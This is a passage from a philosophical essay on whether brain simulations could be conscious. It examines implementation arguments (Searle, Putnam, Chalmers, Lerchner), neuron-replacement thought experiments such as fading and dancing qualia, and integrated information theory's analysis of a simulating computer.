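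This is a strong constraint even for a tiny network. Ten neurons that either fire or don't have 1,024 possible states. An input that is either on or off doubles that to 2,048 cases. In each case, all ten parts must go into the right next state, which makes 20,480 requirements. If a piece of wall had an even chance of meeting each one under a key fixed in advance, its chance of meeting them all would be about 1 in 10⁶¹⁶⁵. The even chance is made up, but the result shows why nobody should expect to find a brain's program in a wall.

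Scheutz describes another way to exclude the wall, which Copeland proposed. The proof that the wall runs WordStar depends on giving non-standard meanings to the terms that describe a computer's architecture, so Copeland required that those terms keep their standard meanings.

### Is anything still in the eye of the beholder?

Searle could accept all of this and repeat that somebody must still supply the key. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, support him with an example from Spencer and colleagues, an electronic gate with two inputs and one output:

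| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 volts means "true" | If 0 volts means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

Under the first key, the output is true only if both inputs are, so the gate computes "and". Under the second, it is true if either input is, so the same gate computes "or". Unlike the key to the clock, both of these keys hold for every input. Bishop and Nasuto conclude that what the gate computes depends on an observer.

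Only the name depends on the observer here. The output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are, whichever voltage we call "true". A functionalist who thinks that experience depends on how the parts of a system affect one another can ignore the names, because the output depends on the inputs whether or not anyone is observing. Searle accepted that we could discover such patterns in a brain. He denied only that they were computations until someone used them as such, but the functionalist's view doesn't require anyone to use them.

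*Searle's Wall* (2013) makes a related objection, arguing that the same charge against motion or meaning would lead to conclusions that nobody accepts. A train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not moving relative to a passenger. We have to choose a frame of reference before we can state its speed, but our choice doesn't make the train move. Similarly, we have to choose a key before we can say which program a machine runs, but the machine may or may not fit that key.

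Some cases are harder because the keys differ in more than names. A device's output might be low if neither of its two inputs is on, medium if one is, and high if both are. If we group medium with low, the device computes "and". If we group medium with high, it computes "or". Each grouping ignores a real difference that the other keeps, and both pass Chalmers's test for every input. Shagrir argues that cases where one system implements several automata at once count against the claim that computation is enough for a mind, since different automata could be enough for different minds. A functionalist might answer that such a system has both minds, or that only the most detailed grouping counts. Both answers need an argument, but neither requires an observer to create the patterns.

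Searle's earlier claim that programs have no causal powers of their own faces a difficulty, because we explain the effect of pressing a key by saying which text editor the computer was running. Searle compared this to saying that a book begins with a passage about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina*, which explains what Tolstoy wrote but not how paper and ink work. However, loading a different editor changes the physical state of the computer's memory, which is why the same key then has a different effect. A functionalist can agree that the program adds nothing to the physical causes and still call it real, just as Searle held that consciousness is real but adds nothing to the causal powers of neurons.

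### Lerchner's mapmaker

Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives a new version of this argument in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that computation requires a "mapmaker", an active agent who already has experiences and who divides continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. If so, computation can't explain where experience comes from, because there would be no computation without experience.

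Lerchner's argument starts from the usual account of implementation, in which a key matches the physical states of a machine with the abstract states of a program. He argues that an abstract state such as "red" is a concept, and that an agent can form it only by meeting many instances of redness and extracting what they have in common. In his view, an algorithm that sorts pictures by colour finds only a cluster of numbers, which becomes a concept of red only for somebody who has seen red. Functionalists think that physics gives rise to computation, which gives rise to consciousness, whereas Lerchner places consciousness and then concepts between physics and computation.

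He accepts that physical systems can settle into stable states without anyone's help, as when a transistor holds steady at 5 volts. He calls this "discretization". But he thinks that assigning such states to a finite set of symbols, which he calls "alphabetization", requires a mapmaker. In his example, one sequence of voltages could represent a melody, the same melody backwards or a stream of share prices, depending on the key used to interpret it.

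The example shows that the voltages aren't intrinsically *about* music or shares. A computational functionalist can agree, because they don't need to claim that a machine's states are about anything until their theory of experience has explained what the machine's parts do. The paper's distinction helps the functionalist, who can base the theory on discretization and leave alphabetization to the people who document the machine.

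Lerchner would reply that physics alone never groups states together. A change from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event in the circuit but makes no difference to the program, and he infers that the program's dynamics follow the mapmaker's rules rather than the physics. But the change makes no difference because of how the gates physically respond. In one common family of chips, a gate responds in one way to any input of at least 2.0 volts and in another way to any input below 0.8. An engineer chose those figures when designing the chip, but anyone can now find them by testing it, and the chip would still respond this way if everyone forgot what it was for. Similarly, a rock's weight doesn't depend on anyone having the concept of a kilogram, although describing it as weighing ten kilograms does.

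Lerchner also argues that the content of a computation has no physical effects, because a logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold and never because something hurts. The same seems true of neurons, which fire because charged particles cross their membranes. Lerchner says that human experience is itself part of the physical process and so has physical effects. A functionalist can say the same about a machine's experience, if that experience consists in how the machine's parts affect one another, so the observation about gates doesn't favour either view.

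He says that a non-living, artificial system could be conscious, but only because of its physical makeup, not its program.

### Mechanisms and metabolism

Bishop and Nasuto agree with most of this but point out that much of it is old. They find earlier versions in Alfred Korzybski's 1933 remark that the map is not the territory, in Searle, and in Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who argued in 1986 that a computation gets its meaning from how people use it. For example, the same program could play chess or control a strip of coloured lights in an art installation.

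Bishop and Nasuto's main addition is a reply to mechanistic accounts of computation, which Gualtiero Piccinini, Marcin Miłkowski and others developed partly so that what a system computes would not depend on an observer. On these accounts, certain mechanisms really do compute, and a computational description is correct only if it corresponds to the mechanism's working parts. Miłkowski adds that natural selection can determine what a biological mechanism is for. Bishop and Nasuto reply that this improves the description, but that the computation still belongs to the description rather than to the mechanism. They argue that evolution favours mechanisms that help an animal survive, and that the same mechanism will fit several computational descriptions, depending on where one draws the boundaries between its states.

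Bishop and Nasuto also argue that if two different machines run the same computation, the computation must be an abstract type, and somebody has to decide which systems belong to it. This objection seems to apply too widely, because "living cell" is also a type, and so is "brain in pain", since no two brains are physically identical. They think consciousness requires a metabolism that continually produces and repairs its own parts, which is itself a type shared by people, mice and many other things. If a type of metabolism can be real without anyone deciding which systems belong to it, they need a different reason to deny that a type of causal organisation can be.

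Bishop and Nasuto offer some evidence that metabolism matters, from a robot that Nasuto and his colleagues built. It was controlled by a living network of rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back commands, yet the system showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto attribute this to the lack of a body with hormones and metabolic needs. But the network also lacked the organisation of a rat's brain, so a functionalist would have expected the same result.

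### Dancing with pixies

Mark Bishop has a separate argument, which tries to show that functionalism leads to an absurd conclusion. By Putnam's construction, a rock goes through states that match any finite run of any program. If running a certain program is enough for having a certain experience, then the rock has that experience, and so does every cloud and river. Bishop calls this "dancing with pixies", because it would fill the world with tiny unnoticed minds.

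Chalmers replies that the rock doesn't run the program, because it would have gone wrong on other inputs. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) accepts a weaker claim than Putnam's, that the rock matches only the trace of one run. He argues against Chalmers that this is enough, because what a system would have done can't affect what it feels now.

Suppose an engineer builds two electronic versions of the machine with the button, then cuts the wire from the button in one of them. On an afternoon when nobody presses the button, both machines go through the same states for the same physical reasons. It seems strange that a wire that had no signal to carry could determine whether a machine feels anything. If the engineer keeps removing whatever the machine doesn't use in that afternoon's run, it will end up able to produce only one sequence, much like the clock.

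A functionalist can answer that the intact machine and its copy do differ on that afternoon. A wine glass is fragile now because of its structure, even if nobody ever drops it. This is a good reply to the charge that counterfactuals aren't physical, but it explains less convincingly why unused structure should matter to experience. Bishop's argument depends on the intuition that it shouldn't. Functionalists need to reject that intuition or find a kind of organisation that is fully active during the run.

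### Organisation without an observer

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, take the second course. They accept that a computation can't produce experience if it exists only under someone's interpretation, and they distinguish three relations that people tend to confuse when they use the word "simulation". A machine externally simulates a brain if people interpret its states as standing for the brain's. It implements a computation if some key holds across all the relevant inputs and disturbances. It intrinsically realises the computation if, in addition, the states in the key are the machine's own, meaning that the differences between them affect how the machine responds to disturbances.

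Kanai and Ma give the example of a machine that stores two digits, x and y. At each step the new x is the old y, and the new y is 1 if exactly one of the old x and the input is 1. The output is x. If both digits start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, the outputs are 0, 0, 1 and 0, counting the one before the first input. A table that listed the right answer for every series of inputs would give the same outputs. But if someone changes y from 1 to 0 after the first step, the machine's outputs become 0, 0, 0 and 0. No part of the table does what y does, so the same change can't be made to it, and Kanai and Ma conclude that the table lacks the machine's organisation.

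This excludes the clock and the rock. Kanai and Ma also try to answer the worry about unused machinery by counting only parts that help produce the machine's current state. The store for y counts because the machine reads and writes it at every step, while the severed wire presumably doesn't. But even a part that is active throughout a run has responses it never gives during that run, and an engineer could replace it with a simpler part that lacks them. Kanai and Ma need to say whether those unused responses count. If they don't, Bishop's engineer can keep replacing parts, and if they do, Bishop's original question arises again.

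Kanai and Ma then prove that if experience depends only on a system's intrinsic causal organisation, and a machine realises the same organisation as a brain, then the machine has the same experience. They say this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The result is useful because it shows that anyone who denies that a particular simulation is conscious must either name some relevant organisation that it lacks or argue that experience depends on something besides organisation.

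Bishop and Nasuto do the latter. They agree with Ryota Kanai that voltages affect one another whether or not anyone is watching, but think two systems could share all of this organisation while only one had a metabolism and therefore something at stake. This view is coherent, but it no longer relies on the claim that computation is observer-relative. It is a theory about which physical facts matter, and it needs to be supported as one.

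### What accuracy would mean on each view

If Searle and Lerchner are right that computation exists only for an observer, a simulation's accuracy would be observer-relative too. A pattern in a computer's memory matches a neuron's −67.5 millivolts only under the code we use to read it as a voltage. This wouldn't weaken the inference from accuracy to reduction, because researchers choose the code before they run the program, and their hopes don't affect whether its predictions turn out right. But as Bishop and Nasuto write, "No increase in computational resolution closes this gap", so greater accuracy would never bring the computer closer to having the brain's experiences.

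Even so, the computer might have experiences, but they would be due to its physics and not to the program as such.

Now suppose that running a program is a physical fact about a machine, as Chalmers, Kanai and Ma think. We could then find out whether a machine has a brain's organisation, but a match between its output and the brain's activity would be weak evidence that it does. A recording of ten minutes of neural firing matches those ten minutes perfectly but has none of the brain's organisation. Correct responses to new stimuli would rule out a recording, but not an enormous table of responses. To rule out the table, researchers would have to change the machine's internal states and check that the effects spread as they would in a brain.

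No real machine would match a brain exactly, so Kanai and Ma add an approximate version of their result. If small differences in organisation make only small differences to experience, then a machine whose organisation is close to a brain's will have similar experiences. They measure closeness by comparing the causal structures of the machine and the brain, not by comparing the simulation's numbers with those measured in the brain.

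They also leave open which level of description to use when comparing the structures. The same computer has one organisation at the level of its transistors and another at the level of the simulated neurons, and both may be real features of the machine. A simulation could match the brain closely at the neuron level but hardly at all at the transistor level.

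## Replacing neurons one at a time

Kanai and Ma's result relies on the assumption that experience depends only on organisation. The best-known argument for that assumption is a thought experiment in which someone takes a person who certainly has experiences and replaces their neurons, one at a time, with devices. Each device responds to every signal as the neuron would have done, and sends the same signals on. The surrounding cells therefore fire as before, and the person says and does exactly the same things. If the person still has experiences when no neurons are left, experience doesn't require neurons.

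Godfrey-Smith (2023) says neuron-replacement arguments have "great intuitive force" and thinks Zenon Pylyshyn may have been the first to give one. Pylyshyn published his in 1980, in the same journal volume as Searle's original paper.

### Fred and the homunculi

Tom Cuda used a version of the argument against Searle's claim that the brain simulator copies the wrong things about the brain. In *Against Neural Chauvinism*, Cuda (1985) imagined a homunculus, a tiny person, who takes over the work of one neuron in the brain of a man called Fred. The homunculus tracks the incoming signals and sends signals on whenever the neuron would have fired. Other homunculi then take over other neurons until, after a trillion or so operations, they are doing the work of Fred's whole brain.

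The result is much like Block's nation of China, but inside a head. People who consider only the finished system tend to find it absurd that it could feel anything. Those who start with Fred, who obviously feels things, have to explain what happened to his feelings along the way, although no operation changed more than one cell or affected his behaviour. They could correctly reply that many tiny changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald, so the argument also needs to consider what the middle of the process would be like for Fred.

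### Searle's three outcomes

Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), told a similar story about silicon chips. Your brain is deteriorating and you are going blind. Doctors plug chips into your visual cortex, which restores your sight, and they keep adding chips as the damage spreads, until your whole brain is silicon. Searle thought that nobody could rule out any of these outcomes in advance:

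1. Your mental life continues exactly as before.
2. Your experience shrinks to nothing, but your behaviour stays the same. When the doctors hold up a red object, you want to cry out that you are going blind, but you hear your own voice say that you see something red.
3. Your mental life continues, but you gradually lose control of your body. The doctors decide that you are brain dead, and you can't tell them that they are wrong.

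Searle considered the first outcome logically possible, but thought it "empirically absurd" to suppose that silicon could duplicate all the causal powers of neurons. Two years earlier, he had written that a thinking machine made of silicon might prove impossible, "but we certainly do not know that yet". The two remarks are compatible, since he presented the later one as an empirical claim, but he cited no discovery to explain his much greater confidence.

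Searle used the story to argue that consciousness can exist without behaviour, and behaviour without consciousness. People with Guillain-Barré syndrome can be completely paralysed and fully conscious, which supports the first half of his claim. His only evidence for the second half is that we can imagine it. His chips also have to match only the inputs and outputs of the whole nervous system. Chips that copy every neuron preserve much more than behaviour, so a functionalist can agree with Searle that behaviour isn't enough for a mind and still expect the person with these chips to have one.

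### Fading qualia

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, used the story to argue for his principle of organizational invariance. Under this principle, two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences when they are in corresponding states. Functional organisation is essentially what he elsewhere called causal topology, and "fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system is disposed to do. Chalmers thought neuron-level detail was probably enough for a brain.

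His argument is a reductio, which assumes that the principle is false and shows that this leads to something very hard to believe. Suppose that a silicon copy of you, called Robot, has your organisation but no experiences. We can turn you into Robot by replacing your neurons with chips, one at a time. The first chip needs converters that turn electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, a digital link can join their chips directly, so chemical signals are needed only at the edges of the silicon. Since you have experiences and Robot doesn't, your experience must either vanish suddenly during the process or fade.

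If consciousness vanished suddenly during the process, replacing a single neuron could remove a whole field of experience. Surgeons could switch that experience on and off by swapping the neuron back and forth. They could then replace the neuron's parts one at a time, until they had narrowed the change down to a few molecules. Chalmers objected that no known fundamental law has such a jump. Tiny causes can have large effects in chaotic systems, but those effects still pass through intermediate values.

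If the experience fades, a person halfway through the process has only faint experiences. Chalmers calls this person Joe and imagines him at a basketball game with a headache. Joe talks about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but sees only tepid pink and murky brown. He complains about the noise, which he experiences as a distant rumble, and about a throbbing headache, which he feels as the mildest twinge. He is conscious, rational and paying attention, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences and has no way to find out. Chalmers found it much more plausible that Joe's experience hasn't faded at all, in which case Robot is conscious too.

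Chalmers accepts that there could be a continuum between experience and no experience, but he objects to what the cases in the middle would be like. His argument therefore avoids the fallacy of concluding that one grain of sand is a heap because removing a single grain never stops a heap from being a heap.

In Searle's second outcome, the patient knows he is going blind and is horrified. Chalmers replied that there is nowhere in the system for that horror to occur. The remaining neurons receive the same signals as before and do the same things, and Searle would hardly say that the chips were horrified. Searle also held that brain activity causes mental states, so he needs to explain what causes the patient's new thoughts.

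Searle would do better to leave out the horror he imagines the patient feeling. According to his connection principle, only something capable of consciousness can have beliefs. He could therefore say that Joe's beliefs fade along with his experience. Joe would still say "bright red", but he would mean it less and less, so he would be losing beliefs rather than holding false ones. Chalmers can call Joe deluded only if whatever plays the role of a judgement in Joe's brain really is a judgement, and Searle denied that.

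### Dancing qualia

Chalmers's second reductio also covers inverted qualia, such as a silicon copy of you that sees blue whenever you see red. Suppose your brain goes from 0 to 100 per cent silicon in ten equal steps. If red and blue are 50 units apart on some made-up scale, and you can notice a difference of 1, then at least one step must change the experience by 5 or more, however the experience changes along the way. The systems before and after that step differ in only a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. For simplicity, we can say that one of them is you and the other is Bill, who sees blue where you see red.

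A surgeon puts a copy of Bill's silicon circuit in your head as a backup, with a switch that selects the backup or your own neurons. While the backup is disconnected, an apple on your desk looks red. Flipping the switch makes you just like Bill, apart from some idle neurons, so the apple should look blue, and flipping it back should make it look red again. But the rest of your brain receives the same signals either way, so you never say "that's odd", look twice or lose your train of thought, even as the colour changes back and forth in front of you. Chalmers found this even harder to believe than Joe's situation, because the change is sudden and you are looking straight at it.

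The switch changes only a tenth of the system because, if it changed half, someone could say that it had created a new person, who wouldn't remember seeing red. Changing so little also makes it harder for Searle to say that your beliefs have faded, because nine tenths of your brain stays as it was and you should keep most of your beliefs. He could say this more easily if the first noticeable change came when most of the brain was already silicon.

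Chalmers admitted that his argument had some loopholes. A change from dark red to a slightly darker red might happen in ten steps, each too small to notice. Qualia at the edge of your attention might also change unnoticed, and a much slower silicon copy couldn't exchange circuits with your brain. He thought it would be arbitrary for nature to allow qualia to change only in such cases.

He also warned that if qualia depend on what the brain is made of, they might be dancing all the time, since the molecules in a brain are constantly changing. Someone who thinks life matters could answer that tissue stays alive through these ordinary changes, but not when silicon chips replace it. This is a reasonable place to draw a line if there is independent evidence that experience depends on life.

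### Could you fail to notice?

Some patients with brain damage are blind but deny it, believing that they have visual experiences when they probably have none. Chalmers replied that the damage affects how these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. This difference is real but doesn't fully answer the objection. We trust a healthy person's judgements about their experience because the mechanisms behind them seem reliable in brains made of neurons. The argument is partly meant to establish that the same mechanisms would be reliable in a brain that is half silicon, so it can't assume this.

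In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) explained how a person might miss the dancing colours. Suppose introspection depends on the signal that the back of the brain sends to the front. If a silicon circuit at the back sends exactly the same signal as before, it isn't absurd to think that the person would fail to notice a real change in experience. A commenter defended Chalmers by noting that he never called such an unnoticed change a logical contradiction, but Schwitzgebel's example also makes the change less implausible.

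Chalmers wrote that there was no point in doing the experiment, because he already knew he would report a constant shade of red. He still expected it to make him more convinced that qualia depend on organisation. By Bayes' rule it shouldn't, because he would give the same report even if his qualia were changing.

Chalmers's argument therefore depends on the general principle that rational, attentive people notice large changes in their experience. People do seem to notice such changes in ordinary life, but those changes come with changes in how the brain works, as Chalmers pointed out about falling asleep. We have no examples in which experience changed while everything the brain does stayed the same, so we can't infer from ordinary life whether people would notice. The principle may still be the simplest view. Anyone who rejects it has to accept that introspection might be badly wrong in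 ways nobody could discover.

### What a neuron does and what it is

Schwitzgebel divides the replacement argument into two premises: that someone could build a functional equivalent of you from a different material, and that this equivalent would be conscious. The neuroscientist Anil Seth gives reasons to doubt the first. In a talk reported by MediaPost, he said of neurons that "you cannot separate what they do from what they are". O'Connor, in *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, gives the example of neurons that interact with the body's metabolism. A complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too.

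A chip that copied only the electrical signals of the worm's RID neuron would be a poor substitute, because RID affects other cells mainly by releasing neuropeptides. A better device would need a supply of these peptides for as long as any living cell nearby had receptors for them. Once none did, a digital message could replace the peptides. If the neuron's metabolism also affects other cells, the device would have to reproduce those effects too, and at some point only another neuron might be able to do everything the original does.

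Chalmers could accept even this. His principle concerns only what would follow *if* something else had the brain's organisation. Mogensen notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with laws of nature that allow only neurons, glia and the like to have that organisation. It would then be true but would not apply to silicon.

Seth's remark could also mean that a device might do everything a neuron does and still not be enough for consciousness, because it isn't alive. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"* notes that he is open to conscious AI that is "in some relevant sense alive". This reading conflicts with the second premise, so the cases of Joe and the dancing colours apply again. If lifeless chips could perfectly replace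 neurons, Seth would have to say that people can lose their experience without noticing, or that beliefs disappear along with life.

These difficulties affect simulations less than chips, because a program can represent metabolism without keeping anything alive. The simulation may be very accurate, but nothing in the computer is alive, and whether that matters is a version of Searle's question about the storm.

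### Implausible, not impossible

Chalmers called the thought experiments a plausibility argument for his principle rather than a proof. He accepted that an opponent could believe in fading or dancing qualia without contradicting themselves. He also limited his conclusion to what can happen under the actual laws of nature.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't show that experience is nothing but organisation. Chalmers calls his conclusion nonreductive functionalism. In this view, the right organisation always comes with experience, but experience might be something further that a law of nature connects to that organisation. Such a law would be like Broad's law connecting ammonia with its smell, except that it would apply to a pattern instead of a substance. The replacement argument could therefore give a reason to think that a simulated brain has qualia without supporting the last step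 of the argument from simulation, that qualia reduce to the parts.

### Bishop's robots

Bishop uses the fading argument against functionalism. To support his view that a machine's unused abilities can't affect what it feels, he imagines a robot, R1, whose program copies the organisation of a conscious system. R1 looks at a red square throughout the run and keeps reporting its colour. At each point where the program could have branched, an engineer deletes a branch that this run never uses. The robot that results, R2, can only go through one fixed series of states.

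If R1 sees bright red and R2 sees nothing, the experience must change somewhere in the series of robots between them. But neighbouring robots in the series differ only in instructions that neither ever carries out. Bishop finds it implausible that such instructions could affect what a robot experiences, so he concludes that R1 and R2 have the same experience. If he is right, Chalmers's answer to the argument about rocks fails.

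Chalmers replied that the deletions gradually destroy the robot's beliefs as well as its experience. R2 says "red" but no longer judges anything, so nobody in the series is both rational and wildly mistaken, as Joe is. Bishop had pointed out that a robot with a broken camera link, whose memory always showed a red square, would also fail to respond to its surroundings, yet its experience would presumably stay the same. Chalmers answered that this robot could still respond to different thoughts, much as a blind person can, while R2 is more like a wind-up toy. He agreed that it is hard to see how unused abilities could affect experience, but said the same is true of any physical property.

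This is a good answer to the charge that the two arguments are exactly parallel. But Searle could say something very similar about Joe, that his words continue while his judgements fade. Chalmers can explain why R2 has lost its beliefs, because he thinks beliefs require an organisation that R2 lacks. Searle can also explain why Joe's judgements fade, based on what he thinks beliefs require. So the fading argument is most persuasive to people who already think that beliefs depend on organisation.

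Conscious Entities' *A new light on computation* (2012) gives an example in which nothing is deleted. Someone named Muhlestein builds the Game of Life from cells that display and detect light, and uses it to run a scan of his friend Woody's brain. He then shines onto the cells the pattern they were about to produce anyway. While the light is on, it determines what each cell does, regardless of the neighbouring cells. If experience requires the cells to depend on each other, switching the light on and off should make Woody's experience stop and start, although every cell goes through the same states as it would without the light. Chalmers could say that Woody's thinking stops and starts too, so Woody is never thinking while failing to notice that his experience has stopped.

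### From a head full of chips to one computer

Someone could accept that chips would preserve experience and still doubt that a computer simulation has any. The chips keep the brain's physical wiring, but an ordinary computer doesn't:

| | What corresponds to a neuron | How one neuron affects another |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | A cell | Through a synapse or a released chemical |
| Head full of chips | A chip | Through a direct link |
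| One ordinary computer | Numbers in memory | A processor reads some numbers and rewrites others |

Chalmers tried to bridge this gap with homunculi. He started with one for each neuron, as in Fred's head. One homunculus then takes over another's job, keeping a written record of each neuron's state. Others do the same, until a single homunculus does everything by reading and changing the records, much like the man in the Chinese room. Chalmers thought the system would have the original experiences as long as the causal organisation survived, even "among a system of marks on paper". He didn't expect the homunculus to share those experiences.

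Doing all the work in one place also makes the system much slower. A processor that updated a billion connections a second would take about 28 hours to update all 10¹⁴ and so simulate one millisecond. That is too slow to control a living body, so the body and its surroundings would have to be slowed down or simulated too.

The extra premise is that stored records can have the brain's organisation if they depend on one another in the right pattern, even when a single processor does all the connecting. The fading argument supports this premise only in part. If experience faded as the homunculi combined their jobs, the result would be another Joe, still talking about bright uniforms. But an opponent could borrow Chalmers's answer to Bishop and say that combining the jobs destroys the beliefs too. Chalmers would reply that a system with one homunculus, unlike R2, would still respond correctly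 to anything that happened. That difference matters if having beliefs consists in such a pattern of responses, but the opponent doubts that it does.

The dancing argument seems more direct. The backup circuit in your head could be an ordinary computer, fast enough to simulate a tenth of your brain. When you flip the switch, the rest of your brain receives the same signals, so you notice nothing. If you couldn't have missed a large change in your experience, the physical wiring inside that tenth doesn't matter.

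But the same reasoning would show that your experience would stay the same if the backup were an enormous table of responses, because you wouldn't notice that switch either. Functionalists usually think a table lacks the organisation that experience requires. If they think switching to the table would change your experience, they have to accept that a large change can go unnoticed, and then they can't use the dancing argument to show that switching to the computer would leave your experience the same.

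Chalmers accepts the extra premise because of his view of implementation, and computational functionalists need something like it for any simulation on an ordinary computer. Searle rejected it, and Beisbart doubted that a processor fetching and storing numbers has the structure of a brain. The premise is also false under integrated information theory, in which a system's physical wiring determines whether it is conscious.

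## Integrated information theory, and what a simulation's reports can prove

Integrated information theory (IIT) expresses mathematically the idea that physical wiring matters. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed it in 2004, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*. Under IIT, an experience belongs to a whole system and is not the sum of its parts' separate contributions. The theory also implies that a perfect simulation of a conscious brain on an ordinary computer would not have that brain's experience.

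IIT is therefore holist about experience, but it doesn't involve causal holism. *Only what exists can cause* (2022), which defends IIT, accepts that someone who can predict each neuron's next state from its inputs can predict the whole network's next state with no extra work. So a supporter of IIT expects a bottom-up simulation of a brain to succeed, as Searle did.

### A system's power over itself

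Integrated information theory (IIT) starts from the properties that all experiences share, whereas most scientific theories of consciousness start from experiments on brains. Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) list five such properties in *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*. An experience exists for its own subject, is this particular experience and no other, is a single whole, has definite limits, and has a structure. For example, you see the left and right sides of a room in a single experience, and you see them as next to each other.

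IIT's supporters then look for a physical counterpart to each property. They define physical existence as cause–effect power, the ability to affect things and be affected by them. The physical basis of an experience must then have this power over *itself*, in a specific way, as a single whole, with definite limits and a structure. A critic can agree that experiences are unified and still doubt that they require this kind of physical unity.

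To measure a system's power over itself, a researcher sets its units to every possible combination of states and records what they do next. The researcher then divides the system into parts, replaces the signals between them with random noise, and checks how much the units' behavior changes. The bigger the change, the more the whole system does beyond what its parts do separately.

Two units are enough to show the idea. Suppose each unit is either on or off, and at every step each copies the other's previous state. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will certainly be off and B on. Now cut the connection from A to B, so that B follows the toss of a coin. A still copies B, but B has only an even chance of coming on, so the probability of that next state falls from 1 to 1/2. In bits, the difference is

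log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1

Cutting both connections would reduce the probability to 1/4, a difference of 2 bits. IIT uses the cut that makes the least difference, since a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. Here are three ways to connect the units:

| Connections | Probability of the next state, uncut | After the least damaging cut | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 1 | 1/2 | 1 bit |
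| B copies A, and A keeps its own state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Each unit keeps its own state | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three pairs are perfectly predictable, but only the first is integrated. In the second, A affects B but B never affects A, so blocking signals from B to A changes nothing. The same is true of any feed-forward system, where signals travel in only one direction.

This is a simplified version of the quantity that IIT's supporters write as φ (lowercase phi). The full calculation also measures how much the present state reveals about the previous one, and uses the smaller of the two results. It then compares overlapping groups of units, and the group with the highest φ counts as a "complex". Groups that overlap with it don't count, so your brain doesn't contain a second subject with one neuron fewer. The units can be neurons or molecules, for example, and IIT again uses whichever gives the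 highest φ.

Capital Φ measures how much consciousness a complex has. To calculate it, a researcher works out what every subset of the complex, taken as a whole, causes and what caused it. In the two-unit loop, A and B affect each other, but the pair has no further effect. In larger systems, many subsets have effects that their members lack separately, and these effects overlap. Φ adds up the contributions of all the subsets and overlaps. Under IIT, the pattern they form determines what the experience is like, so redness and pain are different patterns.

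By this standard, the two-unit loop would have a tiny amount of experience. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) accepts such results and argues that any complete theory must imply that some minimal system is conscious. She considers it unscientific to add a minimum size requirement to a theory just to avoid an uncomfortable conclusion.

### A four-unit system and its simulation

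*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) uses IIT to compare a small system with a computer that simulates it. The paper was posted in December 2024 and revised in March 2025. Four of its seven authors restated the result later that year in the paper by Marshall and colleagues.

The target system has four units, P, Q, R and S, each of which is on or off, so it has 16 possible states. Fixed rules determine which state follows which. The computer simulating it has 117 units, arranged like a very simple conventional computer. Four registers hold the simulated states of P, Q, R and S, and others hold the target's rules as a program. At each step, a selecting circuit uses the program to look up the next state, and a clock then lets the new values into the registers. The computer needs eight updates for every step of the target,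 but the simulated states follow exactly the same sequence as the target's for as long as both keep running.

| | Target | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Sequence of simulated states | The same | The same |
| φ of the whole system | Above 0 | 0 |
| Complexes | 1 | 24 |
| Φ | High for its size | At most 6 in each complex |

The researchers then replaced the target with another four-unit system, which follows Rule 110 and has a very different causal structure. With a new program, the computer simulated this target just as well, but the computer's own causal structure stayed simple and much the same as before. *Only what exists can cause* describes the computer's complexes as small components, such as memory registers and the clock, whose structures are unrelated to the simulated system.

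Findlay and colleagues conclude that, under IIT, a computer could simulate our behaviour without having our experiences, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain". Marshall and colleagues argue that a larger computer of the same design would still break up into small pieces, because all its signals pass through a few bottlenecks. They don't rule out conscious machines, and they propose the same analysis for neuromorphic computers, whose circuits are laid out more like neurons. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) defends the view that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to ours would be as conscious as we are. IIT therefore treats Chalmers's head full of chips very differently from an ordinary computer running the same simulation.

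The study offers an account, which Searle lacked, of which causal powers a brain has and a computer running a program doesn't. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch had already made a comparison like Searle's in *Consciousness* (2014), pointing out that a simulated giant star doesn't bend space-time around the computer. The program could calculate the simulated brain's Φ correctly, just as it could calculate the star's mass, without the computer having that Φ or that mass. *Consciousness and Automated Reasoning* (2020) reports Searle's objection that information exists only for an observer, and Koch and Tononi's reply that by information they mean differences that matter to the system itself.

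IIT also meets Kanai and Ma's demand that anyone who denies consciousness to a simulation should name the structure it lacks. But a functionalist can dispute whether the computer lacks that structure, in the same way that Chalmers could answer Beisbart. The functionalist can argue that if someone switched the register for P from on to off, the other registers would then take the values that Q, R and S would have taken after the same change.

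Supporters of IIT answer that a group of small components counts as one larger unit only if the group is itself integrated. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) suggests that real neurons probably meet this condition, whereas the "virtual" neurons in a program do not. Marshall and colleagues add that the computer's structure doesn't match the target's even when its larger components are considered. This disagreement, like the one between Chalmers and Beisbart, is about which parts of a machine are real units, but IIT at least offers a rule for deciding.

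### Should we believe IIT?

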